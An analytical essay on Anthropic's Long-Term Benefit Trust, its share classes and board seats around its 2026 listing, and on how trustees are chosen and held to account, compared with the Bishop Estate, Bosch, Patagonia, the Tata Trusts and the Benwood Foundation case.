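The trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. Under the plan Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trust would elect first one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has grown to seven seats, and the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026.

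A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held each seat in early October:

- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty.
- Common shareholders had elected Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive.
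- Preferred shareholders, who are mostly investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

Anthropic hadn't said that the trust chose Liddell when it announced his appointment, so loops inferred it by elimination.

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May, leaving the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. Their majority had lasted less than seven weeks. The trust still hadn't replaced Kreps by 7 October, more than four months later. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston, reviewing the trust's influence in 2026, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elects a majority of the board, and the vacancy alone would justify that answer.

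An empty trust seat also gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, more power. Under the charter in force before the listing, he could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, he would have decided. There can be good reasons for a long search, particularly just before a company goes public. But the trustees were responsible for filling the seat, and the founders did not cause the delay by outvoting the trust.

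The trust's majority has another weak point. According to Zinner's chart of Anthropic's votes, one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval comes from the founders or from the directors they elect, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

### The founders' share and the employees' shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, divides the company's stock into five classes. Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock.

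| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total |
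| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Only Classes A and N carry a claim on Anthropic's profits, but the founders' single Class F share decides the general vote by itself. That vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not elect. Preferred shareholders filled one of those three seats until the listing, which left the trust's four seats unchanged.

In the founders' company, each founder still with Anthropic has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four people can therefore direct the 50.1 percent of voting rights. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that these votes don't depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own and that issuing new shares will not dilute them. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities can't revoke.

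Anthropic defends the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have a long record of working together on AI safety, but unlike the trustees, they have a great deal of money at stake. Each founder has between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, counting some stock options and the charity shares that Dario Amodei votes. At the offer price of $83, that is about $20 billion each, and together they have roughly 9 percent of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. The remaining 20 percent would be worth about $4 billion to each of them.

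Outside investors have much less control than the founders. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, and neither can vote its Class N shares on general matters. Anthropic has dealt fairly well with the threat investors pose to the trust, but they are not the only threat it faces.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Before the listing, nothing in Anthropic's charter let other shareholders overrule the trust. Loops found that converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any power to override the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, a contract that Anthropic kept private. The investors' "kill switch" that Fried describes is one such power.

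Anthropic changed its charter again for the listing. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the registration statement for his newsletter, thezvi, and concluded that the founders and employees together "can overrule" the trust. On his reading, Anthropic's last overseers are insiders.

The share classes fit this reading. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, but that vote covers only the other three seats, so they would need a special vote to replace the trust's directors. Class E stock exists only for special votes, and it expires when the founders' Class F share does, as one would expect if Anthropic designed the two to work together.

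This makes Mowshowitz's reading plausible, but his summary doesn't give the majorities required. If the founders needed only half of the Class E votes, a modest lead among employees would be enough, whereas if they needed three-quarters, a determined minority could protect the trust. Having to wait several months before acting would also help the trust, by giving it time to make its case.

Employees do not have equal votes either. Mowshowitz explains that Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity. Someone who pledged $100 million of stock would have about 100 times as many votes as someone who pledged $1 million. Early employees have had the most stock to give, and they have usually worked with the founders the longest.

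Employees provide some check on the founders. Employees who have given much of their fortune to charity have less to gain personally from a rushed release, and some presumably joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But the founders hire the employees and decide their promotions. The trust can't count on employees to side against a chief executive, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

An override can be useful because it gives somebody a way to correct the trustees. Anthropic says the provisions for ending the trust's powers "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The problem with this override is that the trust exists partly to restrain the people who run Anthropic, and on Mowshowitz's reading those people could get rid of it just by persuading their own staff.

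Anthropic also announced the trust in 2023 but kept the agreement private until October 2026, when it filed the document with its registration statement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among 33 exhibits, alongside the founders' agreement. Less than three weeks before the filing, loops had urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement immediately, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs such powerful models. Anthropic can fairly answer that it had described the trust's main features since 2023, and that private companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements. But for three years it cited the trust as evidence of its good intentions while outsiders could not check how easily someone could disable it.

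### After the founders leave

Once most of the founders have left, their Class F share and the employees' Class E shares disappear. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks this will happen well after the period in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right, the trust will have its greatest freedom only after the decisions it was created for have been made.

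The board will also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election in any year. Companies once used such staggered boards to stop hostile takeovers. With seven directors, the groups might have two, two and three members. Public shareholders would by then elect three of the seven, but might be able to replace only one of them each year.

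Today the main risk is that the trust is too weak to resist the founders. After they leave, the risk would be that the trustees become entrenched. The trustees would choose one another and elect most of the board, and if the founders' override expires with their shares, few people could remove them. They would also be the successors of trustees who took office while the founders were in charge, so if friendly consultation biases the choice of trustees now, the effects could last for many years after the founders leave.

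Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T stock will end or pass to the wrong holder. If either happened, the company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. That duty is weak protection, because Anthropic created the trust to make up for the duty's limits.

### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees believe Dario Amodei is about to release a dangerous model. They want to replace him, and the other six founders object.

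The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They have to act through the directors they elect, and they must first agree among themselves. A majority of the four trustees is three, so two who trust Amodei can block the attempt.

The trustees then need votes on the board. If all seven seats are full, the trust's four directors are enough. If the trust's fourth seat is empty, its three directors face the two Amodeis and one other director, and a three-three tie is enough to block the dismissal. Amodei would have a conflict of interest, so the old charter's rule would bar him from breaking the tie, but he wouldn't need to break it to keep his job. If he had to stay out of the vote altogether, the trust's side could win three to two. The trustees would do much better to fill the seat first, but that could take weeks, and if the empty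 seat is the one that needs an additional approval, the attempt might fail at that stage.

One of the trust's own directors might also refuse. Hastings, for example, could decide that dismissing Amodei would do more harm than good. The trust could remove him and elect somebody else, but this would alert everyone to the plan. It would also be uncomfortable, since the trust presumably chose Hastings for his judgement.

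If four directors agree, the board can dismiss Amodei at a single meeting. The founders can't use their 50.1 percent to stop it, because shareholders don't vote on such decisions. In 2024 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that when investors asked whether OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic, he had said it couldn't (*How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*). The trust did not yet elect most of the board at the time. Now it does, so a sudden dismissal is possible at Anthropic too. If it were impossible, the trust would have little power over the chief executive.

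The founders could then respond in several ways.

The founders could keep Amodei on the board as an ordinary director, because their 50.1 percent share gives them control of his seat. If he lost his job, he might also lose his vote inside the founders' company, but the other six founders would still direct that share.

The founders could also try to overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, they would ask employees to vote with them, replace the trust's directors and have the new board bring Amodei back. Their success would depend on the majority required and how quickly they could hold the vote. If they learned of the plan early, perhaps because a director lost his seat, they might win the vote before the board met.

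Employees could threaten to leave, which defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic has added a small deterrent by making employees who join a competitor forfeit their Class E stock. That stock pays nothing, so they would lose only their votes. But those votes might be the way to reinstate Amodei, in which case his supporters would do better to stay and vote.

Finally, suppliers might take the founders' side. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and several of the companies it will pay are also shareholders and lenders. Zinner stresses that these companies' contractual rights don't show that they have ever pressured Anthropic. Anthropic is also less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023, because the offering should bring it about $117 billion and it has to pay about $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year after September 2026.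 A new chief executive would therefore have time to reassure lenders before the company ran short of money.

The trustees could probably dismiss a chief executive whom the employees had stopped trusting. If the employees still supported him, the trustees would probably lose, though they could force the founders to fight in public to win. That gives the trustees some influence, because a founder who would have to win a staff vote to release a model might decide to wait.

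### What the trustees know

Trustees can only object to things they hear about. The Class T stock entitles them to advance notice of certain important actions, which loops says include transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, or most of the company's shares changing hands. This notice is useful, but the events on that list are unusual transactions. A dangerous shortcut in training or testing might involve no transaction, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed, and the trustees would then depend on managers or directors to tell them. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, so they have little time to look for such problems themselves.

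Critics also ask whether the trustees would understand what they heard. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had made his career in that field, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

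Anthropic argues that the good judgement of Stubbs, its latest choice, will carry over from his own field. Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field." He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. He also advises the American government on defence and technology, and has written about making research with AI reproducible. Someone with that background may be better at spotting a weak argument than a specialist who shares the company's assumptions.

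The trust's main task is also to choose directors rather than test models, so trustees without a safety background could elect directors who have one, though so far they haven't. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, a drug company executive, and Liddell, a former government official. Narasimhan knows a good deal about products that can hurt people, and both could hire experts. But OpenAI's arrangement looks better on this point, because a computer scientist, Kolter, chairs its equivalent committee. The trust's vacant seat would have been an obvious place for an AI safety researcher.

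### Who could act against idle trustees?

Founders who overrule the trust are one danger. Another is that the trustees do nothing, and the founders never have to overrule them.

An attorney general oversees OpenAI's nonprofit but not Anthropic's trust, which is a private purpose trust. The parties authorised by its trust agreement therefore have to do most of the enforcing. As of 2023, these were the company itself and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough.

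Neither the company nor its shareholders are likely to sue the trustees for being passive. If the trustees stopped asking questions about safety and re-elected whichever directors management preferred, the company's managers would have no complaint, and most shareholders would probably be pleased, at least while the shares were rising. Both would have a stronger motive to sue if the trustees became too active, for instance by electing directors who kept delaying products. The founders own so much stock that they might themselves qualify to sue. The power to enforce the trust therefore mostly protects the company from overzealous trustees, and humanity, which the trust is supposed to benefit, has no one to sue on its behalf.

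Delaware's Court of Chancery might help if the trustees stopped meeting. A judge would find it much harder to say that the trustees breached their duty by leaving a board seat empty from May to October, because they could reply that they were looking for the right person.

Anthropic could fix part of this by naming an independent enforcer whose successors neither the trustees nor the company would choose. It could also give a state official some of the rights that California's attorney general obtained over OpenAI. Investors might dislike either change, though they have already bought shares that give them almost no control.

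### No known clash

Nobody appears to have reported a public clash between the trust and Anthropic's management. There is also no public record of the trust, or the directors it elected, making the company give up something it wanted. By contrast, Kolter testified under oath that OpenAI's committee formally asked for two delays.

This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since Kolter testified only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees may have changed the company's decisions many times without anyone outside hearing of it. They may also agree with the founders, whose stated views on AI risk are close to the trust's purpose. But a trust that never objected would be just as silent, so the silence isn't evidence of independence. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders, and that its purpose may lead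 it to abandon profitable opportunities. These warnings aren't evidence of independence either, because companies include them to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Better evidence of independence would be a director whom the trust elected despite the founders' objections, or a release that its directors delayed while a competitor gained customers. The trust could also publish a short annual account of the advice it gave and whether Anthropic followed it, leaving out commercial secrets. For now, outsiders can judge the trust mainly by whom it appoints and how quickly. As a listed company, Anthropic must promptly disclose when directors join or leave, so outsiders will at least be able to see how long the next vacancy lasts.

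## Whether another way of choosing successors works better

One way to make Anthropic's trustees more independent is to have someone with no ties to them or the founders appoint their successors. The new trustees would then owe their seats to that person, who may also have their own interests. Other remedies let the board keep filling its own seats. Separating a company's votes from its profits changes what each body can decide, and fixed terms create regular chances to correct a bad appointment.

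### Judges as appointers

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, the last descendant of King Kamehameha the Great, died in 1884 and left about a tenth of the Hawaiian kingdom's land to a charitable trust, with the income to pay for schools. Her will provided for five trustees and let a majority of the Supreme Court's justices fill any vacancy. By 1998 the trust, known as the Bishop Estate, was worth around $10 billion and owned a tenth of the bank Goldman Sachs. The trustees managed the assets themselves, each acting as chief executive of a part.

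The justices had no share in the estate and knew what the law expects of a trustee, so they look like ideal appointers. But the court had held in 1917 that they made these appointments as private individuals, and they did not have to hold hearings, publish criteria or give reasons.

King, Kekumano and colleagues (August 1997) argued in *Broken Trust* that the seats had become political prizes. The five writers included a federal judge, a retired state judge and a former principal at the schools. They calculated that each trustee had received about $900,000 a year over the previous three years, although the princess had probably expected trustees to serve without pay. One trustee had been speaker of the state's House of Representatives and another had been president of its Senate. A third, Gerard Jervis, had served on the commission that proposes candidates for the state Supreme Court.

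That commission made the arrangement circular. The speaker, the Senate president, the governor and the chief justice each chose some of its members. The commission drew up the list from which the governor picked justices, and it alone decided whether a justice stayed for another ten years. The justices then chose the trustees. *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* (1998) reports that unsuccessful candidates for the court recalled that commission members had asked them whom they might name as a trustee.

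Oswald Stender, the trustee whom King and colleagues rated highest, got his seat by accident. A former justice told them that two justices wanted one man, two wanted another, and the fifth held out for somebody else. Then someone mentioned Stender. He arrived ten minutes after the chief justice called him and learned that he had the job.

The justices called the essay inaccurate and distorted in a reply that the Honolulu Star-Bulletin printed as *Justices reject ‘Broken Trust’ criticisms* (1997). The essay relied partly on unnamed sources and didn't prove that any justice had traded a seat for a favour. But people have good reason to court anyone who can give away a job paying $900,000 a year, and those best placed to court the justices also influenced the justices' careers.

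The trustees' record was poor. The will required them to spend the estate's income on the schools, but they never spent more than about $70 million in a year, less than 1 percent of the estate's value. An examiner appointed by the probate court found that they had quietly moved $350 million from the income account to capital. They also used estate money to lobby against a federal law on excessive pay at charities.

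### Twenty-one months to remove them

The essay led the state attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. In December 1997 four of the five justices gave up their power to appoint trustees, saying that continuing would promote "a climate of distrust and cynicism", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees of Hawaii's Wealthiest Charity Make Changes to Quell Criticism*. Bronster asked the probate court to remove all five trustees, and in May 1999 a judge temporarily removed four of them and accepted Stender's resignation. The Los Angeles Times' *Scandal-Beset Hawaiian Charity's Trustees Exit* reported that the federal tax authority had by then threatened to end the estate's tax exemption if the trustees stayed. By the end of that year, all five either had left for good within a few months of one another or were fighting removal.

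Outside appointment did help in one respect, because it protected trustees who sued a colleague. Stender and Jervis sued to remove a fellow trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, over how she ran the schools, and they won. Lindsey's allies could not deny them another term for suing, whereas Debra Turner's colleagues in California did deny her one.

The case is also weaker evidence against outside appointers than it first appears. The justices had appointed trustees for more than a century before a crisis that a court later called unprecedented. The difference was the trustees' pay, which had risen from $50,000 to more than ten times that in a couple of decades, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii*. Hershey's trustees, who chose one another, also had trouble over pay, so very high pay probably corrupts any method of choosing trustees.

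### A judge who chooses in public

The probate court took over the appointments in 2000. In *Master's Report on the Petition for the Establishment of a Procedure*, the court's adviser, Matsubara (1999), had rejected a proposal to let judges of a lower appeals court choose successors instead of the justices, because those judges would also have acted as individuals and been accountable to nobody. A probate judge, by contrast, makes the choice as an official act of the court.

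Under the *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (Circuit Court of the First Circuit, State of Hawaiʻi, 2025), the judge appoints a screening committee of at least seven people, which advertises the vacancy, interviews applicants and names three finalists. After the public has commented, the judge makes separate enquiries and picks one. Trustees serve five years and can ask the court for five more.

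In 2022 the trustees asked the court to review the process and sought fifteen-year terms, which the judge refused. The order also bars sitting trustees and the schools' chief executive from the screening committee, though the committee must seek their views.

The judge who picks the trustees also reviews their accounts and can remove them. Matsubara saw this as an advantage because the court already knew the estate. But a judge who removes a trustee may have to admit to a bad choice. The court has shown some willingness to do so. In 2015 it denied Janeen-Ann Olds a second term, though her seat then stood empty for almost two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hotel exec Mills is named Kamehameha trustee* (2017). Another trustee's term ended in June 2025, and Kamehameha Schools was still announcing finalists that December. Careful public selection is slow, although Anthropic's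 trustees, who have no such procedure, also left a board seat empty for months.

The reform also cut trustees' pay. By 2010 an ordinary trustee earned $108,000, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Probate Court helping pick new Kamehameha trustee*. That was about an eighth of the old average. Trustees' pay and who appointed them changed at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to any improvement.

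People still disagree about who should have a say in choosing trustees. In Kamehameha Schools' *Trustees Response to Special Masters Report on the Trustees Petition for Review* (2024), the trustees argued that Native Hawaiians should have a prominent part in choosing the trustees of a Hawaiian trust. The judge wanted committee members to understand the princess's wishes, but declined to reserve places for any group because that would exclude other qualified people. Whoever appoints the overseers of an AI company whose purpose is to benefit humanity would face the same argument on a much larger scale.

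### Separating the votes from the money

Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and appliances, divides ownership between two bodies. A charitable foundation holds about 94 percent of the capital but no votes. A partnership called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand has about 93 percent of the votes and almost no claim on the profits. The foundation's own board spends the dividends on good causes. The partners, who include people from inside and outside the company, choose their own successors.

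Eldar and Ørberg observe that a foundation funded by dividends might take cash out when the company should reinvest it, because the foundation has projects to fund every year. If Bosch's foundation wanted another €500 million for hospitals, it couldn't vote itself a larger dividend or sell control of the company. The partners could approve either, but they wouldn't get to spend the money.

The split changes what each body may decide, and the partners still choose one another. If they choose badly, the foundation will see its dividends fall but can't vote them out.

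Patagonia, the American clothing company, has a similar division. A nonprofit receives the profits and spends them on environmental causes, while a purpose trust controls the company. Eldar and Ørberg explain that this was done for tax reasons. Because the nonprofit doesn't manage the company, its income from it counts as passive and is exempt from income tax. So Patagonia's use of this arrangement isn't evidence that anyone found it a better way to protect a purpose.

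Separating votes from a claim on profits would help OpenAI more than Anthropic, whose trust already has votes without such a claim. The OpenAI Foundation has both, so it can lose money when its own safety committee delays a release. Giving the Class N stock to a separate body would remove that conflict. But the new body would need a budget, and if the company or the Foundation could cut it, they could use that power to influence the people who are supposed to restrain them.

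### Renewal by colleagues at the Tata Trusts

Trustees who serve renewable terms depend on whoever decides whether to renew them. In Hawaii a judge decides, while at the Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, the other trustees do. The charities own 66 percent of Tata Sons, the holding company of a business group worth more than $180 billion. The two largest, the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust and the Sir Ratan Tata Trust, share several trustees.

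After their longtime chairman Ratan Tata died in October 2024, the trustees of the Tata Trusts resolved to reappoint any colleague whose term ended, with no limit on tenure. No trustee had ever been refused a renewal, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Trusts Tussle*.

The Tata trustees fell out within a year. In September 2025, four of the seven trustees in the dispute opposed reappointing Vijay Singh to the board of Tata Sons as one of the charities' representatives. Outlook Business' *Why Tata Trustees Are Sparring Over Tata Sons Board Appointment* reported that he resigned from that board but remained a trustee. One of the four was Mehli Mistry, whose term as a trustee was due to end on 28 October.

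The Dorabji trust's six trustees were split evenly, with Mistry, Pramit Jhaveri and Darius Khambata on one side and Singh, the chairman Noel Tata and Venu Srinivasan on the other. Mistry couldn't vote on his own renewal, so he lost by three votes to two. He also lost three to two at the Ratan trust, where one trustee didn't take part, according to Outlook Business's *Why Mehli Mistry Ultimately Had to Step Down from Tata Trusts*.

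On an evenly divided board, the side whose member comes up for renewal first can lose that member. Srinivasan's term at the Dorabji trust came up days before Mistry's. If he too had to stay out of his own vote, Mistry's side could have refused him by three to two. It did not, and he became a trustee for life. Under such rules, a side that holds back takes a risk, because the other side may not do the same.

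The trustees who refused to reappoint Mistry may have had good reasons. But they didn't have to prove he had done anything wrong, and anyone on the board thinking of opposing the chairman could see that the last person who did had lost his seat.

Mistry complained to the Charity Commissioner of Maharashtra, the state regulator, alleging poor governance and conflicts of interest. He said he didn't want his seat back. The charities replied that only a serving trustee or a beneficiary could contest the official record of his departure, according to Mint's *Tata Group's November test*. Turner's opponents in California had used much the same argument.

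### Trustees for life

A life seat would have protected Mistry. Three of the Ratan trust's six trustees have one, including Noel Tata and Jehangir Jehangir, who had supported Mistry. Jehangir can keep disagreeing with the chairman without worrying about renewal, but Noel Tata's seat is equally safe, however well or badly he leads the trust.

In September 2025 the Maharashtra government limited life trustees to a quarter of a charity's board, or one on a board of six, unless its founding deed provides for more. The following spring a lawyer and Srinivasan, himself a life trustee at the Dorabji trust, each complained that the Ratan trust had too many. On 15 May 2026 the regulator ordered the Ratan trust's board not to meet until an inspector had reported. NDTV's *Maharashtra Official Orders Tata Trusts To Defer Today's Board Meeting* noted that the trust had received no hearing. The trust argued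 that the limit applied only to new appointments.

During the freeze, which lasted for months, the Ratan trust's trustees couldn't meet to decide how to vote its stake of almost 24 percent in Tata Sons, and Tata Sons postponed its annual meeting. In September the company's board gave its chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, another five years. Noel Tata cast the only vote against, according to the Hindustan Times' *Noel Tata vs N Chandrasekaran*. The charities say that both their board representatives had to agree, and the other, Srinivasan, had voted in favour. The charities took the dispute to the Bombay High Court in November, according to Outlook India's *Tata Trusts Move Bombay HC Against Chandrasekaran’s Reappointment, Seek ₹65 Cr* (2026).

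A limit on life seats is a reasonable way to prevent entrenchment. But enforcing it by stopping the board from meeting weakened the company's owner while its managers carried on. The regulator could have let the board keep meeting and applied the limit as seats fell vacant. The regulator's office told Mint that it had never proposed the limit, which came from the state government, according to the Hindustan Times' *State regulator didn’t propose the rule that froze Tata Trust board*.

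A single long, non-renewable term avoids much of this trouble, because colleagues can't punish a dissenter by withholding a second term, and a poor trustee eventually leaves. But good trustees have to leave on the same schedule, and a trustee who is about to leave may start thinking about the next job. Hershey's ten-year limit sets an end date but doesn't by itself guarantee anyone all ten years. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues can decline to renew them far more often. If its four trustees split two against two, neither side could count on a majority to renew its members.

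### Promises about future seats

In their 2024 resolution, the Tata trustees promised to vote a certain way later, but that didn't save Mistry. American trustees have tried to make such promises binding by contract. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation, Inc*, the Delaware judge Brown (1979) refused to enforce one.

George Thomas Hunter, who controlled three Coca-Cola bottling companies in Tennessee, set up the Benwood Foundation in 1944 and left it his shares. He wanted two bankers and two bottling executives as its trustees. The executives would stop the bankers from selling the companies too cheaply, and the bankers would watch for excessive salaries and waste. After his death the four trustees worried that a vacancy would upset the balance. In 1952 each named a successor (two chose their sons), and the others agreed in writing to elect that person.

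They renewed the agreement several times. The 1972 version also fixed the number of trustees at four and forbade other business while a seat was empty. Then the foundation sold the bottling companies, which removed the reason for the balance. Three trustees wanted to cancel the agreement, though all three had been selected under it or earlier versions. The fourth, Sebert Brewer, refused, and died soon afterwards. The three elected two new trustees, bringing the board to five, and one of the three asked the court to confirm the elections were valid.

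Brown confirmed them. He reasoned that shareholders can agree in advance how to vote because their shares are their own property and they may bargain away their rights. Benwood's trustees owned nothing in the foundation. They had a duty to the public it served, which included using their best judgement about a vacancy when it arose. A person who looked suitable in 1972 might be a poor choice by 1977, and the trustees could not sign away their duty to consider that.

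OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation without shareholders. If its directors promised an investor that a particular banker or safety researcher would join them in 2029, a court following Brown's reasoning probably wouldn't enforce the promise. A court would be more likely to uphold a rule in the founding documents that one director must have worked on AI safety, because the rule leaves the directors to judge who fits, and because Brown stressed that Benwood's own documents required no balance. Anthropic's trust is not a corporation, so the Benwood case doesn't directly govern it, and its trust agreement can set how trustees choose successors.

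The ruling doesn't stop people from keeping such promises voluntarily. Benwood's trustees elected the agreed successor three times between 1962 and 1975. Each time they held an ordinary vote and didn't mention the agreement, so an outsider reading the minutes would have seen nothing unusual.

### Changes for AI companies

Several changes could make the overseers of AI companies less dependent on colleagues and managers. None would help much at Anthropic if its founders and employees can overrule its trust, as Mowshowitz believes.

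**Public appointment.** A government or court could appoint some of the trustees, who would then depend on officials for their seats instead of on their fellow trustees. The record is discouraging both in Hawaii, where the appointers were judges, who ought to be more detached than ministers, and at Italy's bank foundations. A government might also want an AI company's models for its own purposes. Giving it two of five seats would limit the danger. Its appointees couldn't run the company, but they could object or sue without needing their colleagues' votes to keep their seats, much as employee-elected members can on Danish foundation boards.

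**Outside nominators.** An independent committee could widen the search beyond people the board already knows. Hawaii has tried this twice. In 1994 the justices asked a panel of community leaders for a list of candidates, and, according to King and colleagues, the chief justice agreed to choose from it. The panel left out the governor, John Waihee, who had appointed every one of the justices. When its chair delivered the five names, one justice asked, "Where's his name?" The justices ignored the list and appointed Jervis, a friend of Waihee's. Since 2000 the judge has had to choose one of the committee's three finalists. Nominators therefore need a list that the appointer has to choose from. Somebody also has to choose the nominators, and if Anthropic's trustees did so, they might pick people who would nominate the trustees' friends.

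**Dedicated staff.** Trustees with their own staff would rely less on managers for information. The staff could read test results, interview engineers and notice when the company had skipped a safety check. But the trustees would then rely on the staff, who might hope for jobs at the company or soften a report to stay welcome there. Staff who report to the trustees also can't make them act, though they can help trustees who are willing to. At the Bishop Estate, court-appointed examiners reviewed the accounts every year and repeatedly told the trustees to adopt a strategic plan and change how they set their pay, but the trustees did neither. One former examiner, Jim Duffy, told King and colleagues that he couldn't fully grasp everything and that the trustees could outlast any examiner.

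**Published reasons.** Trustees could explain in public why they chose a candidate, declined to renew a colleague or left a seat empty. This would cost little and make drift and favouritism easier to spot, but it would give the trustees' lawyers a larger role, and they may produce reasons too bland to be useful. In 2025 the Hawaiian judge ordered Kamehameha Schools to put filings about trustee selection on its website, because members of the public struggled to find them among the court's records. Nobody seems to have measured whether such openness leads to better trustees. Publishing reasons would probably help most when trustees refuse to renew a colleague. If Mistry's colleagues had had to publish their reasons, outsiders could at least have compared those reasons with his record.
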